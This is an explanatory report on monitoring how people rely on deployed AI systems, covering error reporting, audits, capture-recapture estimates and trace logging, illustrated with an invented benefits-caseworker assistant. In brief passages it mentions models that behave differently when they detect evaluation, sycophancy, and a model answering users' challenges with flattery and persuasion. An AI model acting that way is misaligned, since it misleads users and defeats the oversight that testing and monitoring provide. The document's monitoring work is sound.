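# Monitoring how people rely on AI systems after deployment

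## What human-factors monitoring is and what it has to find out

Human-factors monitoring measures how people and an AI system interact once the system is in use. It covers what users believe about the system and which of its outputs they accept, check or correct. It is part of post-deployment monitoring, which includes any measurement of an AI system that is at least partly in operation. Operators get most of their evidence from what users do, what users tell them, and logs. All three can show no sign of a problem while people act on wrong answers, and much of the work is finding out when that is happening.

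Developers also test AI systems before release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) value those tests but give several reasons why they cannot replace monitoring. Most tests take place in controlled settings. A generative model can respond differently to the same input, so a test only samples its behaviour. Real users ask and combine things in ways that no test set covers. Some models can also detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

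A more basic reason to monitor human factors after release is that a test of the model leaves out the users. Suppose two offices use the same assistant, and it gets 900 of every 1,000 answers right in both. Staff in the first office have time to look things up and catch 80 of the 100 wrong answers. Staff in the second are busier and catch 20. The accuracy score before release was 90 per cent for both, but the first office acts on 20 wrong answers and the second on 80. It is worth recruiting test users and counting the errors they catch, but they would be new to the tool, before habits have formed, and would know they were being watched. A participant in one of the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' paper used the phrase "interpretive drift" for how people's behaviour changes as they keep using these systems.

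### What practitioners say is missing

That paper, NIST AI 800-4, came out in March 2026 and gives a useful overview of the field. It is the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April and May 2025 the center held three online workshops, one for 33 people from federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts, and one with 157 attendees. (Rao and colleagues put the total at over 250, although those three figures add up to 216.) The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and adding others by following references and taking suggestions from attendees. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers under the same themes. This produced six categories of monitoring.

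| Category | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across the infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is it of high quality? |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does the system meet the relevant laws, standards and directives? |
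| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? |

Human-factors monitoring is defined as covering the measurement of "human-system interactions" in general, although the question posed for it sounds as if it were only about the system. Nearly all the difficulties that Rao and colleagues list under it are about the people. The list is the longest of the six, with five gaps (areas that researchers have under-explored) and one barrier (a known obstacle).

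One gap concerns intent and perception. Usage records show what a user typed, but not why they typed it or whether they believed the answer. For example, Rao and colleagues note that Clio, the AI company Anthropic's tool for analysing how people use its models, cannot establish for certain what a user meant by a request. Another gap concerns behaviour. Attendees wanted to know how people change through using AI and how to monitor for sycophancy, the tendency of a model's answers to match what the user already believes at the expense of the truth.

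Operators may also know little about who their users are. One attendee mentioned children, elder care and doctors, and said that who the users are "changes the stakes". It is difficult to learn this without collecting information that identifies people. Many operators already have telemetry, the usage data that a system collects automatically, such as clicks, edits and timings. Attendees thought that practitioners should think harder about what it reveals.

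The remaining gap is research on feedback loops, in which users' reactions to a system's outputs change its later outputs or the data used to judge them. For instance, if a team fine-tunes its model on customer ratings, whatever pleased customers, right or wrong, shapes the model's later answers.

Asking users could address most of this, but the overhead of collecting feedback is a barrier. One attendee expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy. Rao and colleagues, citing the literature, add that people may not report a problem if reporting takes too much effort or if they do not know that they can. So many users will not make the effort to give feedback, and the few who do are unrepresentative.

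Rao and colleagues list another difficulty, fragmented logging, under operations. Logging is fragmented when the records of one interaction sit in separate systems and nobody can reliably join them. This makes it harder to debug a service and keep it running, but it also hinders anyone who wants to know whether a user accepted a wrong answer. That person needs the answer as the user saw it, the source material behind it, a record of what the user did next, and an independent finding on what the right answer was. If the answer is in a chat service and the user's next action is in a case file, with no common identifier, the operator can count answers and decisions but cannot tell which decision followed which answer. Some use leaves the organisation no record at all, because staff take work questions to AI services on their personal accounts.

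As Rao and colleagues make clear, NIST AI 800-4 is a record of practitioners' views. They did not test any monitoring method, so their list does not show which survey or log design works. The workshop quotations come from notes, since nobody recorded the sessions, and the literature search stopped at June 2025. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the papers, which Rao and colleagues suggest could be a sign that the subject is under-explored. The difference could equally reflect which papers the team looked for, and they cite a warning that useful methods may exist in research that goes by another name. For trust and reliance, at least, such research goes back decades.

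The practical guidance that attendees asked for was still not available late in the year. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 people on incidents involving "super intelligence", lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

### Trust, reliance and the difference between them

A commuter asks a chatbot every evening which train home is running during engineering works. Her trust is an attitude, meaning how far she expects the answer to be right, while her reliance is a behaviour, such as walking to the station for the 18:40 without checking the timetable. If the chatbot is right on 80 evenings out of 100 and she expects it to be right almost always, she overtrusts it. Going to the station when the answer is wrong is over-reliance, and disbelieving a right answer and paying for a taxi is under-reliance.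 Appropriate reliance means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones.

Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. A commuter may doubt an AI system's answer but follow it because her phone is about to die, or trust the answer completely but still check it because she cannot be late. It is therefore hard to infer reliance from a survey about trust, or trust from a record of clicks.

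Even a perfectly accurate level of trust does not get her home. Suppose she knows that the chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time. Her confidence then agrees with the actual share of correct answers, and this agreement is what calibration means. But it does not tell her which 20 evenings are the bad ones. She could follow every answer, or she could follow 80 in 100, picked at random, to match the chatbot's record. Over 100 evenings she could expect this:

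| | Follows every answer | Follows 80 in 100 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, followed | 80 | 64 |
| Right answer, rejected (under-reliance) | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong answer, followed (over-reliance) | 20 | 16 |
| Wrong answer, rejected | 0 | 4 |
| Appropriate reliance in total | 80 | 68 |

Rejecting some answers at random makes things worse, because she avoids four bad trips but loses sixteen good ones. To do better than 80, she needs a way to tell wrong answers from right ones, such as the timetable. An operator can therefore learn little from the share of answers users accept alone. An acceptance rate of 80 per cent is consistent with the right-hand column, but also with a commuter who checks every answer and never makes a mistake.

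*The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment in which people searched for information with a chatbot, found that trust in chatbots was associated with more accurate final answers when the chatbot was correct and less accurate ones when it was wrong. An operator therefore can't judge from a rise in trust alone whether users are better off.

These ideas come from research on automation in cockpits, on ships and in factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse (over-reliance), its disuse (neglect, which they commonly attributed to false alarms) and its abuse (automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance). In 2004 Lee and See's *Trust in automation* reviewed the research on trust and established the distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. It describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*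 drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. It also describes the opposite failure in paper mills, where some operators undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

Much of what people ask an AI system is less clear-cut than whether a ship is on course. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers have stretched the idea of calibrated trust well beyond the problems it suits. Judging whether trust matches a system's real quality requires knowing which outputs are correct. They imagine a hiker in bad weather whose decision tool recommends the left-hand path because it is shorter. The path is indeed shorter, but the hiker who takes it finds no shelter from the storm, slips and suffers a head injury. By the definitions above, the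 hiker relied appropriately on a correct answer, so those definitions miss what went wrong.

The objection is sound where the user's goals are unsettled or no answer counts as correct. The definitions still work for well-defined problems, as Benk and Sokol themselves accept. An operator therefore has to separate users' questions that have a checkable answer from those that don't, and speak of over-reliance only for the checkable ones.

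### An assistant for benefits caseworkers

Both kinds of question are common in public benefits. Whether a household of four is over the income limit can be answered from the rules, but whether a client should apply now or wait until her working hours settle down may not be. Caseworkers, who help people to claim, already have AI tools for such questions. Esposito, Giannella and colleagues describe one, a Nava Labs chatbot that explains programme rules in plain language. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which covers a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, reports that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40 per cent on average but that usage tended to decline. A usage count alone cannot explain the decline, because the number of questions would fall whether caseworkers had lost faith in the tool, learned the rules well enough to do without it, or slipped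 back into old routines.

In an invented example, caseworkers at an office ask a similar assistant 10,000 questions a week, often while a client waits on the phone. They read the answer and record their decision in a separate case-management system. Every answer has a button under it for reporting an error, and the office receives 24 reports a week.

That is 0.24 per cent of all answers, or about one report per 417 answers. A manager who has to say whether the assistant is safe to keep may find the figure reassuring, and it is the only figure about errors available without anyone looking for it. What do the 24 reports show about the other 9,976 answers?

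## Estimating the failures that users do not report

Taken alone, the 24 reports show very little. A wrong answer leads to a report only if a caseworker notices that it is wrong and then bothers to press the button. So the number of reports is a product of four things:

reports = answers × share wrong × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

The office knows that there were 10,000 answers and 24 reports, but none of the three shares. Suppose that caseworkers report 20 per cent of the errors they notice. Two quite different situations then produce the same count:

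| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share wrong | 4% | 8% |
| Wrong answers | 400 | 800 |
| Share of errors noticed | 30% | 15% |
| Errors noticed | 120 | 120 |
| Reports (20% of those noticed) | 24 | 24 |
| Errors nobody notices | 280 | 680 |

The manager sees 24 reports in both cases, but in case B the assistant is wrong twice as often and caseworkers miss 680 errors a week instead of 280.

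A trend in reports is no easier to interpret. Suppose the office starts in case A and reports fall from 24 a week to 12. The developers may have halved the error rate to 2 per cent, or caseworkers may have got used to mostly right answers and stopped checking, so that they notice 15 per cent of errors instead of 30. The first change would leave 140 errors a week unnoticed, and the second would leave 340. A redesign that makes the button harder to find could also halve the count. A rise in reports can be good news if it comes from caseworkers who have learned to check.

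The formula also assumes that every report concerns a real error. People complain about correct answers too, so someone has to check the reports before counting them.

### Failures that leave no sign in the conversation

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count unreported failures in ordinary chatbot use. They took 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users let researchers publish in return for free access to ChatGPT. AI annotators found a failure in 62,557 of them (63 per cent). In 12 per cent of the failed conversations the failure was visible, meaning that the user corrected the AI, complained or repeated the request. In 79 per cent it was invisible, because the user gave no overt sign of it. The other 9 per cent were mixed, because the user reacted to one problem and missed another. An operator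 who looked only for overt signs would pick up about a fifth of the failed conversations.

To label the conversations, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) first tagged each one separately with signals such as a factual error, false confidence or a correction by the user. Opus 4.6 then used the tags to decide whether the conversation had failed, whether the failure was visible, and what type it was. Potts and Sudhof measured agreement between annotators with kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For the decision about failure and visibility, kappa was 0.84 when the annotators worked from the tags alone, 0.77 with both tags and transcript, and 0.62 with only the transcript, so some of the agreement comes from starting with the same tags.

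Potts and Sudhof sort invisible failures into eight types, and the three most common could all happen at the benefits office. In a "confidence trap", the assistant confidently states last year's income limit and the caseworker writes it down. In a "silent mismatch", she asks about a family with a lodger and gets a competent answer about a family without one. In a "walkaway", the answer does not settle her question and she closes the window without saying so. Four of the other types are conversations that drift off the subject, go round in circles, contradict themselves or recover only partly. The last type covers failures with no clear pattern.

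A caseworker who walks away may know that the answer was useless. Invisible failures therefore include both errors that nobody noticed and errors that somebody noticed but did not report. The reporting chain separates the two, and operators need to as well, because a better report button helps only with errors that people have noticed.

These figures are uncertain because users who say nothing may be satisfied. Someone who gets what they need and leaves looks just like someone who gave up. In about 63 per cent of the conversations (coincidentally the same as the failure rate), the user wrote only one message and so had no later turn in which to object. In conversations with more than one turn, the invisible share of failures drops to 50 per cent, which is a fairer measure of what users let pass when they had a chance to respond. The labels are also weakest where silence is the main evidence.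 For walkaways, kappa was only 0.16 when annotators had just the transcript.

Agreement between annotators shows only that labels are repeatable, not that they are correct. The measured failure rate also depends a good deal on how failure is defined. In an earlier version of their study, Potts and Sudhof used a different labelling scheme on 168,563 WildChat conversations and counted a failure only where the user's goal was not met. The failure rate was 18 per cent. The invisible share was 78 per cent, almost the same as in the later version, so it looks much more stable than the failure rate.

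AI annotators can also miss problems that users notice. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise answers that users had objected to, once with the user's feedback and once without. They then selected the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. An AI judge preferred the fixed answer in 34 per cent of these cases for a large revising model and 54 per cent for a small one. Which real answers were fixed is uncertain, because human and AI verdicts on that agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.24). When the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and so knew which revisions had fixed them, the judge preferred the fixed answer more often, in 55 and 81 per cent of cases respectively, but still missed many corrections.

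WildChat's conversations are also old, dating from April 2023 to May 2024, so Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of its single-turn prompts to four newer models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent for the original answers to under 10 per cent, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The fall is real progress, even though Opus 4.6 graded some of its own answers. The finding about invisibility is much weaker, because no user read the new answers and so none could have objected to them.

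Both authors work at Bigspin AI (Potts is also at Stanford University). According to TWiT's *Can Your AI Be Failing Silently?*, the company analyses conversations between people and AI to find failures of this kind. It therefore stands to gain if operators worry about them. The data and code are public, so a sceptic can relabel a sample to check the results.

It would be a mistake for the benefits office to multiply its complaints by five on the basis of the 79 per cent figure. That figure describes general chat under one labelling scheme, and it counts a correction typed into the chat as a visible sign of failure, though typing a correction takes less effort than filing a report. The study gives good reason to think that users stay silent about many failures, but the office has to measure how many go unreported in its own service.

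### Who complains, who rates and who answers surveys

The number of complaints depends on who the users are. In a companion study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had an AI model rate how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 27,000 WildChat conversations. Among the most fluent users, 59 per cent of failures were visible, compared with 12 per cent among the least fluent. Fluent users also ran into more failures (in 64 per cent of their conversations, against 24 per cent) and set the AI harder tasks. The link between fluency and visible failure held up when Potts and Sudhof allowed for conversation length and task difficulty. But the link is partly circular, because the model counted pushing back and refining answers as signs of fluency, and these reactions also make failures visible. Still, if novices replace experienced caseworkers, reports could well fall even though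 the assistant has not changed.

Some users cannot tell that anything is wrong. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 regular users of chatbots and identified four barriers to useful feedback. One is that users cannot verify the answer, which no button design solves. Others may notice a problem and be talked out of it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes and the model responded with flattery and other persuasion.

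Few people press rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6 per cent of turns and in 2 per cent of conversations. Using a model to judge the mood of the developers' next messages produced a signal for about 8 per cent of turns, nearly all of it negative. This gives an operator many more cases to look at. But as Nam and colleagues point out, it measures perception, and a developer can be annoyed by a right answer or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

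The design of feedback buttons also affects what users report. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* and found that 8 had no way to give feedback. The others almost always asked for negative feedback but much less often for positive, so an operator can learn little from comparing the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up across products. Some hid the buttons until the user hovered over the answer or pressed and held it. In tests with 13 eBay users, some of those who had to report a serious problem passed over the thumbs and looked for a "report" option or customer support. Participants also disagreed about whether they were rating one answer or the whole feature. The worst errors may therefore reach customer support but be missing from the ratings, so an operator should combine ratings,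 reports and support requests before counting failures.

Ratings can mislead even when there are many of them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had chosen to rate. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was lower than average when users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that went against their own values, and these users often said they regretted it. Users gave lower ratings when they recognised the harm, which makes ratings a poor measure of accuracy, apart from any effects of training on them.

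Pop-up surveys have a similar problem, but the direction of the bias is unclear. One attendee at the NIST workshops expected mainly unhappy users to answer. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 survey about AI assistants, suggests that enthusiasts are more likely to respond, since 81.4 per cent of the people who finished it were daily users, compared with 28.7 per cent of those who stopped partway. Satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly between the two groups, but only 20 of the people who stopped partway had rated it, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. Neither group includes people who never started the survey.

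Suppose the office shows a pop-up after 1,000 randomly chosen answers and gets 60 replies, of which 54 (90 per cent) are satisfied. If all 940 caseworkers who did not reply were dissatisfied, the satisfaction rate for all 1,000 answers would be 5.4 per cent. If they were all satisfied, it would be 99.4 per cent. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range can be narrowed only by making assumptions about the caseworkers who did not reply. Comparing how often the two groups use the assistant would at least show whether their usage differs. Some satisfied caseworkers may also have accepted a wrong answer.

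### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way to find the share of wrong answers is to have experts check a random sample, whether or not anyone complained. A review of US hospitals shows how much harm reporting systems can miss. The health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) identified cases of harm among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded them. OIG's report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that about half were missing. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), the patients were among 770 discharged in October 2018, and hospitals had not captured 49 per cent of the 266 events that OIG followed up. Often staff had not considered the event to be harm, or said that recording it was not standard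 practice.

An older OIG study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, put the captured share at only 14 per cent, but it covered only incident reports, while the later study also included other surveillance systems. In *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, OIG also found that 15 of 94 captured events were serious enough that hospitals had to report them to outside authorities, but hospitals reported only 5 of them.

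At the benefits office, someone draws 400 of the week's 10,000 answers at random, and experts check each one against the programme rules and the facts the caseworker gave. This takes 40 hours at six minutes an answer. The sample has to come from all the answers, because choosing those with complaints would bring back the bias that the audit is meant to avoid. The experts need a written definition of a wrong answer before they start, or they may repeat the hospitals' mistake. They should not know which answers users reported. Questions without a checkable answer need a separate count.

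The experts find 32 errors in the sample of 400, or 8 per cent. Another random sample would have given a slightly different number, so the office also needs a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95 of every 100 such audits. The Wilson method, which works well for small proportions, gives an interval of about 5.7 to 11.1 per cent. The 4 per cent error rate in Case A lies outside this interval, so the audit has ruled out the reassuring explanation of the 24 reports.

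If about 800 of the week's answers are wrong, the 24 reports cover 3 per cent of the errors. That 3 per cent is the share of errors that caseworkers notice multiplied by the share of noticed errors that they report, and the audit cannot separate the two. If caseworkers report 20 per cent of the errors they notice, they notice 15 per cent of all errors, as in case B, but if they report 60 per cent, they notice only 5 per cent. To find out how many errors caseworkers notice, the office would have to measure it directly, for instance by planting errors.

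A much smaller audit would not have been enough. Four errors in 50 answers is also 8 per cent, but the interval would run from 3.2 to 18.8 per cent, which would not rule out case A. Even 400 answers measure change only roughly. If next month's audit finds 20 errors, the apparent improvement from 8 to 5 per cent could still be chance. Rare errors are harder to detect. If the assistant gives disastrous advice once in 1,000 answers, a random sample of 400 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. To find such errors, the office can draw an extra sample from the riskiest questions, but it would need to weight those results before including them in the overall rate.

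An AI checker could read all 10,000 answers, but people would have to check its accuracy. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which used AI to find mistakes in published AI papers, shows one way to do this. The researchers reviewed all 316 potential mistakes that their checker had flagged in 60 randomly chosen papers, to see how many were false alarms. They also inserted 90 errors into 15 papers to see how many it would miss. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so having experts read a random sample of the answers that the checker passed would also help.

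### Estimating the total from two detection channels

Suppose the office runs such a checker over the week's answers, and experts confirm 200 of the errors it flags. They also confirm the 24 errors that caseworkers reported. Six errors are on both lists, so the office knows of 218 wrong answers. It can use the overlap to estimate how many other wrong answers are on neither list.

The idea is to treat the caseworkers' reports as a test of the checker. Of the 24 errors they reported, the checker had found 6, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of all errors, then its 200 are a quarter of the total, which must be about 800:

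200 × 24 / 6 = 800

That leaves about 580 wrong answers that neither the checker nor the caseworkers caught. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Software engineers have long used it to estimate the defects left after an inspection, and *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to incomplete logs of AI agents.

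An overlap of six is too small for a precise estimate. The Chapman estimator, a standard correction for small numbers, gives 717 instead of 800. The variance formula in *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 300 to 1,130. That interval includes both the 400 errors of case A and the 800 of case B, so this method, unlike the audit, could not have distinguished the two cases. Its advantage is that it uses lists the office may already have.

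The calculation also assumes that an error on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. In practice some errors are easy for everyone. A wrong dollar amount stands out to a checker and a caseworker alike, while a missing exception to a rule may escape both. Suppose there really are 800 errors, half of them easy and half hard:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
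| Actual number | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Checker finds | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Caseworkers report | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Expected on both lists | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |

The estimate is now 200 × 24 / 10 = 480, although the true total is 800. Nearly all the reported errors are easy ones, so they overstate the share of errors that the checker finds. It finds 10 of the 24 reported errors, or 42 per cent, but only 25 per cent of all errors. If the office's own two channels favour easy errors in this way, its real total is above 800. *What Prediction Markets Can See* had the same problem with two automated ways of picking out markets on a topic. They flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 in common, which gave an estimate of 91. The study treats that number as a sign of what the two methods miss, because methods that tend to find the same markets make the estimate too low.

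The estimate can also be biased upward. If users tend to notice faults that AI judges miss, as the experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest, the two lists will overlap little even when the total number of failures is modest. The lists alone cannot show which bias is stronger, so the office needs occasional audits to check the estimate.

False reports also inflate the total. Suppose 6 of the 24 reports were complaints about right answers. The correct calculation would be 200 × 18 / 6 = 600, and including the false reports would overstate the total by a third. Ecologists have the same problem with genetic sampling. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that a misread sample creates a "ghost" animal that never appears in another sample.

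Bad record-keeping has the same effect. To know that six errors are on both lists, the office has to match each report to the exact answer that the checker flagged. If the report form does not store the answer's identifier and staff can match only four of the six, the estimate rises from 800 to 1,200 even though the number of errors is the same.

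## Designing a log that can reconstruct an interaction

The office needs only one stored identifier to match a report to the answer it concerns. To find out why the answer was wrong and what the caseworker did with it, it needs records from several systems and a way to join them.

For example, on Tuesday 6 October 2026, a caseworker on the phone with a client asks the assistant whether a family of four earning $792 a week is under the income limit. The limit rose from $3,380 to $3,480 a month on 1 October, but the assistant uses the old figure and answers that the family, at $3,432 a month, is over the limit. The caseworker tells the client, who does not apply.

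She typed the question into a web page, the interface. A gateway, which checks logins and forwards requests, passed it to a retrieval system that searches the programme manual for relevant passages. The gateway then sent the question and the passages to an outside company that runs the model. The model asked for a calculation, and an income calculator converted the weekly pay to a monthly figure. The model wrote its answer, the interface displayed it, and the caseworker entered her decision in the case file. With invented retention periods, the six systems hold this:

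| System | What it records | Its own identifier | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Page views and clicks | Browser session | 14 days |
| Gateway | Login, times, failed attempts | Request number | 30 days |
| Retrieval system | Search terms, passages found | Search number | 7 days |
| Model provider | Prompt, answer, model used | Response number | 30 days |
| Income calculator | Inputs and result | Job number | 90 days |
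| Case file | Decision and reason | Case number | 7 years |

### Where the links break

No identifier appears in more than one row. An analyst could try to match records by caseworker and time, but a caseworker may ask three questions about two clients within five minutes.

Timestamps are also less reliable than they look. Suppose the answer appears at 10:14:30 and the caseworker saves her decision at 10:17:10. If the case system's clock is four minutes slow, it stamps the decision 10:13:10, before the answer appeared. A program that links each answer to the next decision would link this answer to a decision about another client.

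On 20 November, 45 days later, a colleague reviewing the case notices that the family qualified. By then only the calculator's log and the case file still exist. They show that the calculator worked and that the caseworker turned the family away, but not what the assistant told her or which edition of the manual the figure came from. A retrieval log, had it survived, might also have misled the office. If it named only the "income limits table" and staff updated that table in place, anyone who looked it up would find the correct limit, even if the assistant had retrieved an outdated one.

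The office cannot get access to most of the provider's records. Attendees at the NIST workshops complained that they could not see what outside applications did with their data. Rao and colleagues, citing the literature, write that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that privacy commitments to business customers may also prevent sharing. The office should therefore save whatever the provider returns with each answer, rather than rely on requesting it later.

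If the caseworker had asked a chatbot on her own phone, the case file would be the office's only record, and no choice of identifier could change that. The office could add a box to the case file where staff can report using another AI tool, but those who broke a rule by using one would have a reason to leave it blank.

### What practitioners record

Many teams monitor their systems without recording what users do with the output. For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Of these, 77 per cent said they monitored systems in production: 47 per cent with automated techniques, 19 per cent manually, 9 per cent through user feedback and 2 per cent with a mixture. Their summary of the data these teams collect includes predictions, response times, error logs and bills, but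 nothing on whether a user accepted an output.

About a third of the participants also described difficulties with monitoring. Extra work and cost, including storage for large volumes of monitoring data, made up 40 per cent of these difficulties. Connecting monitoring tools to existing systems made up 21 per cent, which is only a handful of comments. The participants were volunteers from social media and members of a paid panel, and 35 per cent of them lived in Pakistan, so the 77 per cent is not an estimate for the whole industry.

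In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) argue that monitoring tools capture pieces of information in isolation, so people have to join them by hand when an alert goes off. They held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. In four of the groups, participants said that gaps in coverage kept them from telling a serious fault from a harmless change. The gaps were especially troublesome where one team's system handed over to another's. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a configuration change in its incoming data. Another noticed only after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data.

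Often the data already existed but wasn't linked. One participant said their team tracked configuration versions but didn't automatically compare them with sudden shifts in the output. A team in another group wanted to collect customer feedback but had nowhere in its product to ask for it.

This is good evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. The study covered systems that make predictions and recommendations, not chat assistants, and the researchers relied on what people told them without inspecting dashboards or incident tickets. They say only that fragmented tools "likely" contribute to the gaps. They also cite a different survey in which 77 per cent of respondents had no monitoring tools or only custom-built ones, which does not contradict Naveed and colleagues' 77 per cent because a team with a custom-built tool is still monitoring. Participants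 in two groups warned that extensive monitoring sets off many false alarms, so the office would do better to link its existing records before collecting more.

### Passing one identifier between systems

The way to link them is to create one identifier when the caseworker asks her question and have every system store it. The linked records form a trace, and engineers call each step in it a span. Systems usually pass the identifier using Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. It puts the identifier in a header, a line of data that travels with a web request without appearing on the screen. For the caseworker's question the header might be:

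`traceparent: 00-7c1e9a40b2d3485fa6e0c95d1b7f2e38-3f9b6c02d17ae845-01`

The first two digits give the version of the format. The next 32 characters are the trace identifier, which stays the same all the way through. The 16 after that identify the span that sent the request, so they change at every step. The final 01 means that the sender is recording this trace. The process works like this:

1. The interface generates a random trace identifier, stores it with the question and sends the header to the gateway.
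2. The gateway stores the trace identifier, creates a span identifier for its own work and notes the interface's span as the parent.
3. When the gateway calls the retrieval system or the calculator, it sends the same trace identifier with its own span identifier in the third position. Each of them then does what the gateway did.
4. An analyst who later searches for the trace identifier gets all the records, and can tell from the parent spans which step led to which, even if the clocks disagree.

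The trace still ends at the provider, which may ignore the header and is unlikely to share its internal records anyway. The gateway should therefore store the provider's response ID in its own span, so that the office can quote it if it needs to ask the provider about an answer.

The trace breaks again at the case file. The caseworker reads the answer and types her decision into another program some minutes later, so no web request carries a header between the two. The office has to build this link itself. It could have caseworkers open the assistant from inside the case file, which would send the case number with the question. It could also add a button that copies the answer and its trace identifier into the case note. The button identifies the exact answer but doesn't help when a caseworker types the result in her own words. The case number still works then, but it can't distinguish between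 several answers about the same client, so it makes sense to have both.

Sampling can leave the office without the records it needs to reconstruct an interaction. Tracing tools often keep only some traces to save money, which is fine for studying response times. But if the office keeps 10 per cent, it will have a trace for only two or three of the week's 24 reports. If the interface and the gateway each sample 10 per cent at random, independently of each other, the office will have both parts of the trace for only 1 per cent of answers, or 100 of the 10,000. The systems can avoid this mismatch by following the sampling decision passed on in the header, but the office still has to keep at least a basic record of every answer to have one for every report.

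### The record, field by field

A complete record of the question on 6 October could look like this:

| Field | Question it answers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | Which records belong to this answer? | 7c1e9a40b2d3485fa6e0c95d1b7f2e38 |
| Conversation, case and user | Who asked, about which client, and what came before? | Conversation 5512, case 20871, caseworker K17 |
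| Question | What did the user ask? | "Family of four, $792 a week. Under the income limit?" |
| Model requested and model used | Had the provider changed the model? | Requested "large"; "large-0912" answered |
| Prompt version | Which standing instructions did the model have? | Version 41 |
| Sources retrieved | What did the model have to go on? | Income limits, September edition, match score 0.91 |
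| Tool calls | Did a tool get a wrong input or return a wrong result? | Income calculator: $792 a week in, $3,432 a month out |
| Confidence signal | Did the system give any sign of doubt? | None |
| Text shown | What did the user read? | "The limit for a family of four is $3,380 a month, so this family is over it." |
| Warnings shown | Did the interface tell the user to check? | "Check the current manual", inside a closed panel |
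| Sources opened | Did the user look at the evidence? | None |
| Time to decision | How long did the user take? | 160 seconds, from 10:14:30 to 10:17:10 |
| Action and edits | Did the user accept, change or reject the answer? | Accepted; copied into the case note unchanged |
| Final outcome | What happened to the client? | No application sent |
| Later corrections | Did the answer turn out to be wrong? | 20 November: limit was $3,480, family qualified |

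With this record, an investigator can find the cause in minutes. The calculator was right and the model repeated its source accurately, but the retrieval system was still supplying September's limits, so a better model would not have helped. The investigator can also search for every other answer since 1 October that used the same edition, and the office can call those families back.

The log has to record the displayed text from the interface, because what appears on the screen can differ from the model's output. An interface may shorten a long answer or put a warning in a panel that stays closed until clicked. Someone reading a log of only the model's output would conclude that the caseworker saw the warning, or that there was none.

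The log should record what each confidence score measures. The 0.91 in the example measures how closely a passage matched the question, not how likely the answer is to be right. In this case, the passage matched well but was out of date. The log should also record whether the user saw the score.

Clicks and timings need cautious interpretation. A caseworker who opened no sources may have checked a printed manual, and one who took 160 seconds may have spent 150 of them talking to the client. The field for the user's action needs an "unknown" value. Without it, someone will eventually count missing data as acceptance, and any later measure of reliance will include that error.

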